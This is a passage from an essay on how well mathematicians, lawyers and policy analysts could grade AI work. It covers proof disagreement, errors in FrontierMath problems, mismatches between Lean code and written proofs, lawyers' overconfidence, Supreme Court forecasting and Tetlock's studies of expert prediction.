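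Mathematicians agree much more about ordinary proofs. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments counted as a proof. The mathematicians agreed strongly about the typical proofs, but disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. They also knew that many colleagues might not share their view of the unusual ones.

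These were all short arguments. Research proofs can run to a hundred pages, so missed errors probably cause more of the disagreement about them. An employer could reduce differences in standards by giving clear instructions about how much detail a proof needs, but those instructions wouldn't help a grader who had overlooked a mistake.

### Judging a proof without knowing its author

Mathematicians also consider who wrote a proof when they judge it. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews with nine mathematicians about six arguments, which the interviewers attributed to either mathematicians or undergraduates. The mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. Nine people are too few to show how large the effect is in general.

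Some of this is sensible. If a colleague skips a step, the step is probably routine, whereas a student who skips it may not know how to do it. An AI system may skip a step for either reason, and a grader can't tell which from its reputation, because the same system may produce both good and bad proofs.

A reader may also be used to proofs that are mostly right. Suppose a reader accepts every valid proof and catches 80% of invalid ones. If 10 of 100 proofs from colleagues are invalid, the reader accepts 92, of which 2 are invalid. If 60 of 100 AI proofs are invalid, the same reader accepts 52, of which 12 are invalid. The share of invalid proofs among those accepted rises from about 2% to 23%, even though the reader's skill hasn't changed.

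### Errors in problems that experts wrote

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The AI system submits only a final answer, which a program checks, so nobody has to judge a proof. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours or more.

Many of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42% of the set. The rate was similar in the hardest tier, where 19 of the 50 problems had errors.

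Epoch AI gave the number of corrections but not the kinds of errors, though less direct accounts offer some hints. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, calls them "small but critical" and reports that AI systems' scores rose after the update while their ranking stayed broadly the same. The reference site systems-analysis.ru mentions changes to both the wording of problems and how the program evaluates answers. Scores may have risen because systems had been losing marks for correct answers.

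Some of the faults behind the 42% may have been in the wording or the code, so the share of problems where the mathematicians' answers were wrong could be lower. The figure still shows that errors can survive expert vetting when few people will ever solve the problem independently. The writer of such a problem hears about a mistake only if someone works for hours, gets a different answer and reports it. AI systems seem to have supplied some of this missing feedback. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them before it published new scores.

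### Marking AI proofs by hand

A correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning was valid, so developers who want to test proofs still need people to read them. In July 2025 OpenAI reported that three former medallists had independently marked its model's proofs for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI finalised the scores once all three agreed. Their agreement is reassuring, but the final scores don't show how often they disagreed at first. An employer who wants to measure inter-rater agreement should keep the marks that graders give before they confer.

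Research problems are harder to mark than olympiad problems, which have known solutions and marking schemes. In February 2026 OpenAI tried its model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from leading specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. The specialists had already solved the problems, which helps, but an AI proof may differ from the known solution and still be correct, so a grader has to check the whole argument.

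### What Lean can and cannot check

Software can check some proofs more strictly than any referee. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the user writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from its rules. It will reject a proof with a wrong sign or a missing case. Mathematicians who write proofs in Lean therefore get immediate, exact feedback on whether those proofs are valid. Voevodsky turned to proof-checking software partly because of his experience with undetected errors.

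But someone still has to check that the code states the intended theorem. When Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the result never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *a* − *b* is at least zero for all natural numbers *a* and *b*. Anyone who meant ordinary subtraction would have a valid proof of a statement they didn't intend. A reader has to know the definitions in the code, as well as the mathematics, to notice this.

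This leaves people to choose and translate the problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 open problems that an AI system must prove or disprove in Lean. Bloom, a mathematician, selected them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, with a budget of $300 per problem.

Another difficulty is that the proof in Lean may not match the one on paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the expression x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is −1 or more. The researchers wrote a faulty proof that factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is easy to refute, because at x = 0 the original expression is 1 and the factorised one is −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the faulty proof into Lean code, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and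 Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong.

A company that used Lean's result as the answer key for its graders would record that written proof as valid and mark down the grader who had correctly rejected it.

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in important work too. In September 2026 OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI supplied a written paper and Lean code. An estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of one function to control another, but the closest estimate in the code needs five, so the code proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code differ in both an estimate and the argument for it.

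They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and a mismatch is a much smaller problem than a false theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, who led the study, believes the code represents a solution to the problem. OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. But mathematicians who study the paper to learn the method can't rely on the code as evidence that what they read is correct. Like Kempe's readers, they could have a true theorem and a faulty proof.

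Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate written mathematics faithfully in every case. They show that the task is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will ever stop. Translations can still be good most of the time, and a specialist can still compare a particular paper with its code.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, and according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. OpenAI warned that some of the others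 could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Infobae still reported three withdrawals on 29 November.

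Those 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total. This figure isn't an error rate, because it leaves out undiscovered mistakes and includes revisions that may have been minor. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about results without a Lean proof.

Random sampling would give a better estimate. If specialists fully checked 50 randomly chosen manuscripts without Lean proofs and found serious errors in five, the best estimate of the error rate would be 10%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The specialists could still miss errors, so the estimate might be too low.

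Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. A mathematician who sees only the successes can't tell how often the model succeeds or which kinds of problem it fails on, much as an employer learns little from tracking only the people hired.

Some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. Rejecting unintelligible papers probably saves editors a good deal of time when the authors are human. With these manuscripts, the same habit could lead them to reject a correct result, so clumsy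 writing can mislead graders just as polished writing can.

### Whether a result matters

Mathematicians can disagree widely about the merits of a proof even when its validity isn't in question. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked mathematicians to assess a single proof for its beauty, intricacy, precision and usefulness. *As Thurston Says* reports that the proof came from a book of famously neat ones, and that 112 mathematicians rated how well each of 20 adjectives described it. One group rated it highly for beauty, precision and usefulness, another only for usefulness, and a third gave it low ratings for everything. Neither the mathematicians' field nor their career stage explained the differences.

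More encouragingly, *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) found extremely close agreement among 38 mathematicians who compared several proofs of the same proposition by how well each explained it. Explaining well is a different quality from beauty, which may be why agreement was closer here. Choosing between two proofs may also be easier than rating one alone. If so, employers could get more consistent grades by asking for comparisons. But close agreement doesn't show that mathematicians can predict which proofs others will find useful in twenty years.

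OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use to describe forces between particles, has already led to a dispute about how important the work is. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the theory exists in the strict mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists held back the 1,147-page proof while they examined it, and later released it with their assessments. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post, the assessments of the main result were mostly checks that the Lean code agreed with the written claims. The blogger rejects the claim, made by some, that the work solves half of the prize problem about the theory, and he sees in it few of the new ideas that he thinks physics needs. Other specialists may value the work more highly, and a closer reading of the code wouldn't settle that disagreement.

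## Lawyers

A shopkeeper asks a lawyer whether she can end her lease early. In a memo, the lawyer cites a statute and two court decisions, gives the deadline for sending notice, explains that a clause in the lease lets the shopkeeper leave, and predicts that she would win if the landlord sued. Someone grading a similar memo from an AI system would have to judge all four parts, and lawyers get very different feedback on each.

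Lawyers grading AI work can look up its citations and deadlines the same afternoon. Checking a deadline still takes some skill, since the lawyer has to know which event it is counted from. But a lawyer who gets a deadline wrong will often find out soon, because the client may lose her rights and complain.

It's hard for a lawyer to learn from drafting a clause that lets a tenant leave a lease early. A court will interpret the clause only if somebody starts a dispute, which could happen in ten years or never. A lawyer who has drafted 200 such clauses and seen two of them in court has learned something about those two. The other 198 may have stayed out of court because they were clear, or because the tenants never wanted to leave.

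The prediction gets the worst feedback. If the shopkeeper and the landlord settle, no court decides who was right. If they go to trial, the verdict depends on the facts, the judge and the landlord's lawyer as well as on the reasoning in the memo.

### Settlement as missing feedback

A lawyer who settles a case learns what the other side would accept, but not what a court would have decided. If a shopkeeper pays $20,000 to get out of her lease, she might have owed nothing in court, or $60,000. Both lawyers can tell their clients they got a good deal, and nobody can prove either wrong.

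In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues followed 481 cases that American lawyers had expected to go to trial within six to twelve months. Only 31% did, while 59% settled and the rest ended in some other way, such as a dismissal. Verdicts are probably even rarer among disputes in general, since the lawyers had chosen cases that were heading for trial.

### Litigators' predictions about their own cases

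Each lawyer in the study named the minimum result that would count as a win, such as an acquittal or a certain sum of money, and estimated the chance of getting that or better. The researchers phoned after the case ended to learn the outcome. The lawyers' estimates averaged 64%, and they reached their goals in 57% of cases.

The gap was wider among the most confident. Lawyers who were 86% to 100% sure succeeded only 70% of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. The least confident group was underconfident, giving themselves a 27% chance on average but succeeding in 48% of cases. So the lawyers had some ability to tell strong cases from weak ones, but their percentages were too extreme. UCI News also claims that the more confident lawyers met their goals less often than the others. That doesn't fit these figures, which show only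 that they fell further short of their own estimates.

Experience made no clear difference. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were 63% sure of success and succeeded in 55% of cases, while the rest were 65% sure and succeeded in 57%. But years in practice is a crude measure, because senior lawyers may take harder cases and the researchers didn't ask how many similar cases each lawyer had handled. An earlier Dutch study by Marijke Malsch found that criminal lawyers who specialised were better calibrated. Hogarth's account would predict this, because specialists see more cases of the same kind.

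The follow-up interviews suggest one reason experience might not help. The researchers asked the lawyers whether they had met their minimum goal, without reminding them what it was. About 66% said yes, although only 57% had. Of the 208 who had fallen short, two-thirds were somewhat or very pleased with the result. Some may have been right to be pleased, if bad evidence had come to light in the meantime. But a lawyer who remembers the goal as lower than it was can't learn much from missing it. A lawyer who is 64% sure of success, and thinks they succeed 66% of the time, will also see no reason to be less confident.

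The researchers asked some of the lawyers to list reasons why they might fail before giving their estimates. This didn't lower their average confidence. Only 3% of the first reasons they gave concerned the skill or preparation of the lawyers on either side, while over a third concerned the facts of the case and a quarter the judge or jury. If the lawyers were right about these reasons, a verdict is weak evidence of how good anyone's legal work was.

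Overconfidence may also come partly from taking a side. In experiments going back to 1993, students randomly assigned to one side of a dispute tended to overestimate the strength of that side's case. A grader doesn't represent anyone, so litigators who are too sure of their own cases might be more realistic about an AI system's memo. The study didn't test this, since every lawyer in it was predicting the outcome of their own case.

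### Rejected offers

When a client turns down a settlement offer and goes to trial, a researcher can compare the offer with the result. Kiser, Asher and McShane did this for 2,054 California civil cases in *Let's Not Make a Deal* (2008). They counted an error whenever one side did no better at trial than it would have done by accepting the other side's last offer. For example, a plaintiff might demand $500,000 from a defendant who offers $200,000. If the award is $150,000, the plaintiff has made an error, and if it is $600,000, the defendant has. If the award falls between the two offers, neither side has made an error.

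Plaintiffs made errors in 61% of the cases and defendants in 24%. The average cost of an error was $43,000 for plaintiffs and $1.14 million for defendants.

A sensible gamble can fail most of the time, so the plaintiffs and their lawyers did not necessarily judge badly. A plaintiff who turns down $100,000 for a 30% chance of winning $1 million will make an "error" 70% of the time and still get $300,000 on average. Something like this seems to have happened in California. Based on the averages that Kiser and colleagues report, plaintiffs who went to trial got about $420,000 more per case, before legal costs, than they had last been offered. A few very large awards probably account for much of that gain, so most plaintiffs would still have been better off settling.

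Errors depended more on the kind of case than on the lawyer. Plaintiffs made errors in 81% of medical malpractice cases but only 44% of contract cases, while the lawyers' years of experience were not among the best predictors of errors. Lawyers who also worked as mediators did somewhat better. In 21% of their cases neither side made an error, compared with about 15% in the main sample. Regularly hearing both sides of a dispute may be good practice, but the people who become mediators may also have been more realistic to begin with.

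Lawyers as a group don't seem to have improved. In a 1964 sample, neither side made an error in 27% of cases, and by 2004 that had fallen to 14%. Lawyers could have followed the results throughout, because the figures came from a weekly publication about California verdicts. This is only weak evidence that lawyers got worse, since the mix of cases that reach trial may have changed, but it gives no sign that they learned from each other's mistakes.

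The study has two large gaps for someone choosing a grader. It leaves out settled cases, because they have no verdict to compare with the offer. It also leaves out cases that ended on a point of law, such as those where the judge ruled that the claim had no legal basis. Kiser and colleagues wanted to study settlement decisions, and they explain that such results often reflect a legal mistake by the losing lawyer. But those cases would have revealed the most about legal reasoning. Clients also have the final say on whether to settle, so they may have made some of the errors against their lawyers' advice.

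### Experts against a simple model

The US Supreme Court mostly decides questions of law, so predicting its decisions seems closer to judging a legal argument. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) compared forecasts from legal experts with those from a statistical model, made before the Court heard each case in the term that began in October 2002.

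Of the 83 experts, 71 were academics and 12 were appellate lawyers, and 38 had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. They forecast cases in their own fields and could use any information they liked.

The model used six facts about each case:

- which court the case came from
- its subject area
- what type of party had brought it to the Supreme Court
- what type of party was on the other side
- whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative
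- whether the party bringing the case argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

The researchers used the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided to work out how each justice tended to vote when these facts were present. The model had no information about the content of the statutes or precedents.

A statistical model correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes in 68 Supreme Court cases, while legal experts were right in 59% of their predictions. The Court reverses most of the decisions it agrees to review, so someone who predicted a reversal every time would probably have beaten the experts too.

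The experts predicted individual votes about as well as the model did, getting 68% right to the model's 67%. But they had trouble predicting Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote. When the other eight justices split evenly, a forecaster who is right about all eight but wrong about O'Connor gets the outcome wrong.

Two cases about admissions at the University of Michigan show what the model lacked. The university considered race when admitting students to both its law school and its undergraduate college. The six facts were the same in both cases, so the model predicted that O'Connor would vote against the university both times. But she voted to uphold the law school's policy, which assessed applicants individually, and against the college's, which gave some applicants automatic points. A lawyer who read the briefs would have known about this difference, though not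 necessarily how much it would matter to O'Connor.

The experts did better than the model in cases about "judicial power", which mostly involved narrow points of procedure. One was about whether an employer could move a worker's lawsuit from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the justices would unanimously affirm the lower court's decision, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. There were only eight judicial power cases, but the result makes sense because legal knowledge should help most where the answer depends on the wording of a statute and on earlier decisions. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Martin and colleagues, 2004), a longer account of the same contest, reports that the model did particularly well in cases about economic activity.

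The contest covered only one term of the Supreme Court, which is an unusual court. It chooses many of its cases because lower courts have disagreed about the law, so few have an obvious answer. The researchers also asked only whether the Court would affirm or reverse, and lawyers often care more about its reasons. The model predicted 51 outcomes correctly, but it couldn't have graded a brief. An expert could correctly see that one side had the better argument and still get the forecast wrong because five justices disagreed.

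### Correction by other lawyers

Lawyers also get feedback that doesn't depend on who wins. A supervisor may return a junior lawyer's memo a day after it was drafted with many corrections, noting for example that a case is out of date or that the argument skips a step. This feedback is quick and specific, and it concerns the same kind of work that a grader of AI memos has to judge. A few years of it could teach someone a great deal about legal reasoning, even if none of the cases reached court.

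The accuracy of this feedback depends on the supervisor. A junior lawyer can check her comment that a case is out of date, but her comment that a judge would never accept an argument is an opinion, which may come from cases that settled before a judge ruled on it.

The supervisor gets useful practice too, since looking for faults in other people's drafts is closer to grading than writing her own is. But fewer people correct her corrections, and a junior may hesitate to tell her that a paragraph she deleted was right. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found that lawyers with more years in practice were no more overconfident than the rest, though they expect many of the most overconfident to be senior partners, who may not usually have anyone else review their cases. The worry about missing review still seems reasonable, especially because a company hiring graders is likely to look for senior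 people.

Judges learn of their mistakes through appeals. An appeal court that overturns a ruling normally explains why, so the trial judge learns what the mistake was. But this happens only if the losing side appeals, and many people can't afford to or don't think it worthwhile. Appeals also work better for questions of law than for predictions about people, such as the bail decisions discussed earlier. This may be one reason Shanteau listed court judges among the poor performers.

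### When agreement makes an answer right

When the highest court interprets an unclear statute, its answer becomes the law, even if most lawyers had expected a different one. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the Supreme Court is infallible only because it is final. This makes an appeal court's correction different from a laboratory's, since a laboratory that measures the clay in a soil sample finds something that was true before anyone looked.

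Lawyers' agreement about what the law means can also help to make their reading correct. If lawyers have read a standard lease clause the same way for forty years, thousands of tenants and landlords have signed leases on that basis. A court then has good reason to adopt the usual reading, partly because people have relied on it. Agreement among ten competent lawyers about such a clause is therefore better evidence than agreement between two astrologers about a horoscope.

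Kahneman and Klein require a check that colleagues' good opinion of an expert reflects successful performance. This is difficult to check for lawyers because their success partly consists of persuading other lawyers.

Even in law, agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. In the 1980s many British councils signed interest-rate swaps with banks, presumably after taking legal advice. In 1991 the House of Lords ruled that councils had no power to make these contracts, so the contracts were void. Graders can also agree and be wrong about a fact, for example if all three accept a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

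### Invented and misused citations

Invented citations became a well-known problem in 2023, when two New York lawyers filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Lawyers for the other side, the airline Avianca, told the court they couldn't find several of the decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The experts who judged AI answers about scholarly papers seldom set out to check citations. Litigators might do better, because they know an opponent has a reason to look for mistakes in their citations. But they can also get used to relying on that opponent to catch mistakes. When lawyers grade an AI memo, there is no opponent, so a citation they don't check might not be checked by anyone.

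A grader can find out whether a case exists in a minute or two. To find out whether it supports the memo's argument, she has to read it, and a hurried grader is more likely to miss something at this step. A memo might have 15 citations, one of them invented and two of them to real cases that don't support the argument. A grader who looks up all 15 will find the invented one. If she then reads five of the 14 real cases, chosen at random, she has about a 60% chance of coming across at least one of the two misused ones. An experienced lawyer could improve those odds by starting with the citations that look least plausible, if the AI system misuses cases in ways she recognises.

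### Marking partly correct answers

Many answers in legal work are only partly right. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 115 questions from German university exams in tax law. They divided each reference solution into legal statements, each worth a set number of points, and an answer could earn partial credit for a statement. A language model marked the answers, and the researchers had people mark some of them too, to check its marking.

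Three evaluators with a background in tax law marked the same 20 statements, and all agreed on the mark for only three. Their intraclass correlation was 0.37, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This statistic measures how far differences in the marks reflect differences between the statements rather than between the evaluators. Two of the evaluators agreed moderately with each other, and the third agreed only weakly with either.

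Wind and colleagues conclude that awarding partial credit in tax law is inherently subjective. That may be true, but with three graders it's also possible that one misunderstood the marking scheme, and twenty statements are too few to tell. The systems were fairly weak by current standards. The best one got 39% of the points, while students averaged between 54% and 63% depending on the area of tax law. Stronger systems would make different mistakes, and graders might agree more or less about how to mark them.

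Across 59 statements, the language model's marks matched the evaluators' average quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would mean that both put the answers in the same order). This correlation doesn't measure how well the evaluators agreed with each other, though an employer who saw only that figure might think they had agreed.

Averaging several graders' marks is still worthwhile. If one grader's marks have a reliability of 0.37, a standard formula gives about 0.63 for the average of three similar graders. Reaching 0.8 would take seven, which is expensive when the graders are tax lawyers.

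Asking narrower questions may be cheaper than paying several graders. Lawyers would probably agree more often about whether a memo gives the right filing date than about whether a half-explained argument deserves two points out of four. A company could test this by measuring how often graders agree on each kind of question, then pay for several graders only where one isn't enough.

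## Policy analysts

Suppose a policy analyst advises a city to make its buses free to reduce car traffic. The city does, and traffic falls by 4% over the next five years. The analyst still can't tell whether the advice was good. Petrol may have become more expensive, or more people may have started working from home, and nobody can observe how traffic would have changed if the city had kept charging fares.

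Many policies never get a randomised trial or a comparison with similar cities, and five years later the analyst may be working on something else.

People may also disagree about what the policy was for. If a city makes its buses free and traffic hardly changes but poorer residents travel more, a councillor who wanted emptier roads will call the policy a failure, and one who wanted to help the poor will call it a success.

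Clients often reward analysts for something other than accuracy. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) includes a story about Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate in economics, who worked as a statistician during the Second World War. He found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless and advised his superiors to stop using them. They replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes". Similarly, an inaccurate policy report can be useful if it helps a minister defend a decision.

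Public debate rewards confidence. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), the psychologist describes a producer choosing between two guests. One confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia, and the other explains why things will probably stay as they are. The producer picks the first, who may never have to account for the prediction.

Vague wording makes it even harder to learn. In 1961 American military planners thought a proposed invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, but in their report to President Kennedy they wrote only that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this as encouragement. The invasion failed, and nobody could score the forecast against the result, because "a fair chance" is compatible with either outcome.

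### Parts of the work that people can check

The memo on free buses might also summarise studies from other cities, estimate how much fare revenue the city will lose, and predict whether the council will approve the plan by June. A reader can compare the summary with the studies the same day. The council's vote will show within months whether the prediction was right, and the lost revenue will appear in next year's accounts.

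Analysts who work on budgets can get fairly good feedback. The US Congressional Budget Office, for example, publishes comparisons of its past projections with actual results. The cost of a single new law is harder to check, because the accounts may not separate it from the cost of older programmes.

Graders can also catch some reasoning mistakes without knowing the outcome. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who believes there is a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%. A grader who knows the rule can reject an AI memo that gives 1% for both the year and the century, whether or not 1% is the right figure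 for a year.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions and checking them against events, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism, who made predictions inside and outside their own fields.

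Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and that the expert rated how likely each one was on a scale from 0 to 10. This design probably explains why a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, counts 82,361 predictions, roughly three times the count of about 28,000 in Cato Unbound.

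The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. The experts did beat undergraduates (Mandel and Barnes, 2014, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*), but in their own fields they had trouble beating experts from other fields. They were also overconfident. Events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

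Tetlock found that accuracy depended more on how people thought than on their qualifications or politics. The people he called foxes drew on many ideas and expressed more doubt. They made better forecasts than the hedgehogs, who explained most things with one big idea and were very sure of their conclusions. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%. Hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them, perhaps because a specialist can always find facts that fit a favourite theory.

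Tetlock and colleagues say that the study did not show that experts were no better than chance, and that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. The study still became famous as proof that experts are useless. The World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future* repeated a reviewer's line that experts forecast worse than "dart-throwing monkeys". The British politician Michael Gove cited the book during the debate over leaving the European Union, when most experts were against him.

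The exaggeration may come partly from confusing calibration with discrimination, since an overconfident expert can know more than a random guesser and still score worse.

Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the test may have been too hard on experts. The random guesser had some help, because the researchers had already divided the future into three sensible possibilities. A person who knew nothing about economics might not know whether to expect growth of 2% or 20%.

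The study did not rule out forecasting more than a few years ahead. Tetlock had also asked some experts in 1988 and 1997 for predictions about the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 he could check them. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to borders. The samples were small, and the forecasters had little time to think. Still, the nuclear result makes sense, because a weapons programme takes years and needs particular materials, so specialists have signs to look for.

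All of this concerns forecasts. Tetlock himself thinks political experts are very good at asking useful questions and setting out the options. An employer hiring someone to check AI briefings for missing options can't learn much from that person's record of predicting elections.

### Canadian intelligence analysts

Mandel and Barnes found a much better record among 15 Canadian intelligence analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal versions of reports they wrote between 2005 and 2011. Two outside experts then checked what had happened.

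Of 1,514 forecasts by intelligence analysts, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The Brier score was 0.074 (calibration error 0.016 − resolution 0.182 + uncertainty 0.240). The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 20% for Tetlock's best foxes. These results are hard to reconcile with Shanteau's list of poor performers, which includes intelligence analysts.

Experience helped here. When one event happened and another didn't, senior analysts had rated the first as more likely about 95% of the time, and junior analysts about 91%. The analysts' main fault was too little confidence. If they had said 90% whenever they said 75%, and made similar changes elsewhere on the scale, their average calibration gap would have shrunk from about 13 percentage points to under 5. They could hardly have known this, because intelligence organisations seldom check how accurate their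 forecasts were.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warned against comparing the two studies directly. Tetlock's experts had done worst on long-range questions, often five years or more ahead, whereas 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year. Tetlock's experts were also anonymous, while the Canadian analysts usually consulted colleagues and had to defend their forecasts to managers, who reviewed every one. Such review probably discourages wild claims, and it means the organisation is partly responsible for the analysts' record. An analyst hired to grade AI memos alone at home may not do as well.

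The questions were different too. Tetlock set the questions for his experts, but the Canadian analysts mostly chose what to predict. One of their forecasts was that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. Always predicting no change would probably have given the right answer to many such questions. Tetlock compared his experts with a rule of that kind, but the 76% measures only how much better the Canadians did than someone who stated the base rate every time.

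In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) later tested whether easy topics explained the good results. They examined another 3,622 forecasts and were able to convert words such as "likely" into numbers for 2,013 of them. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and they found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason.

For policy advice, the biggest gap in the first study is that Mandel and Barnes scored only plain forecasts, which made up about 60% of the 3,881 judgments in the reports. Another 25% explained why something had happened, and 15% were conditional, meaning that they said what would follow if something else happened first. "If the city makes its buses free, traffic will fall" is a conditional forecast, and nobody can score it if the city keeps its fares. Policy advice depends most on conditional forecasts,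 and the analysts' excellent record doesn't cover them.

They also excluded about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, mostly because the wording was too vague to tell whether the event had happened. Counting these forecasts as partly right or unknown raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

### Forecasting tournaments

In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence services began a series of tournaments in which teams competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which recruited volunteers. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analyses more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of these volunteers made about 199 events over two years. The volunteers knew more about politics than most people, and those who forecast well tended to keep doing so, which would be unlikely if they had just been lucky.

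The researchers also assigned volunteers to different conditions to test ways of improving accuracy. Training in probabilistic reasoning helped, and so did working in groups that shared information and discussed their reasons. Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds* puts the advantage of teamwork at about 10%. The best teams had Brier scores similar to the Canadian analysts'.

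Forecasting tournaments work because the organisers write questions with clear answers and then check the forecasts against what happened. This gives forecasters the feedback that policy work usually lacks, but only on questions that events will settle within a reasonable time. Becoming very good at predicting whether a treaty will be signed by March teaches a forecaster little about whether the treaty is a good idea.

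Training can help people use past cases too. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes a method in which experts list earlier situations that resemble the present one and rate how similar each is. With this method, their accuracy at predicting decisions in eight conflicts rose from 32% to 46%. If an AI memo recommends free buses because they worked in another city, a policy grader could similarly ask how much the two cities have in common.

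The tournaments didn't settle whether outsiders forecast better than professional analysts. One study compared a prediction market inside the intelligence services with probabilities that readers had inferred from analysts' reports. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* points out that the same readers also made their own forecasts after reading the reports, and that these were slightly more accurate than the market's. The reports may therefore have contained good information that their wording didn't convey.

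### Academics predicting results in their own subjects

Policy analysts often rely on social scientists to predict what a policy will do. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested this kind of prediction in an experiment where people pressed two keys on a keyboard as fast as they could for different rewards. They asked 208 academic experts on decision-making to forecast which incentives would make people work hardest. Pope (2017) reports that the academics forecast fairly well, but by several measures no better than students and other non-experts.

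In their full paper, DellaVigna and Pope found that the academics' forecasts were closer to the results than those of non-experts, but that the academics were no better at ranking the incentives. The average of the academics' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of their individual forecasts. A company that wants to know which of two policies will work better may therefore gain little from hiring a single professor, and more from averaging several people's answers.

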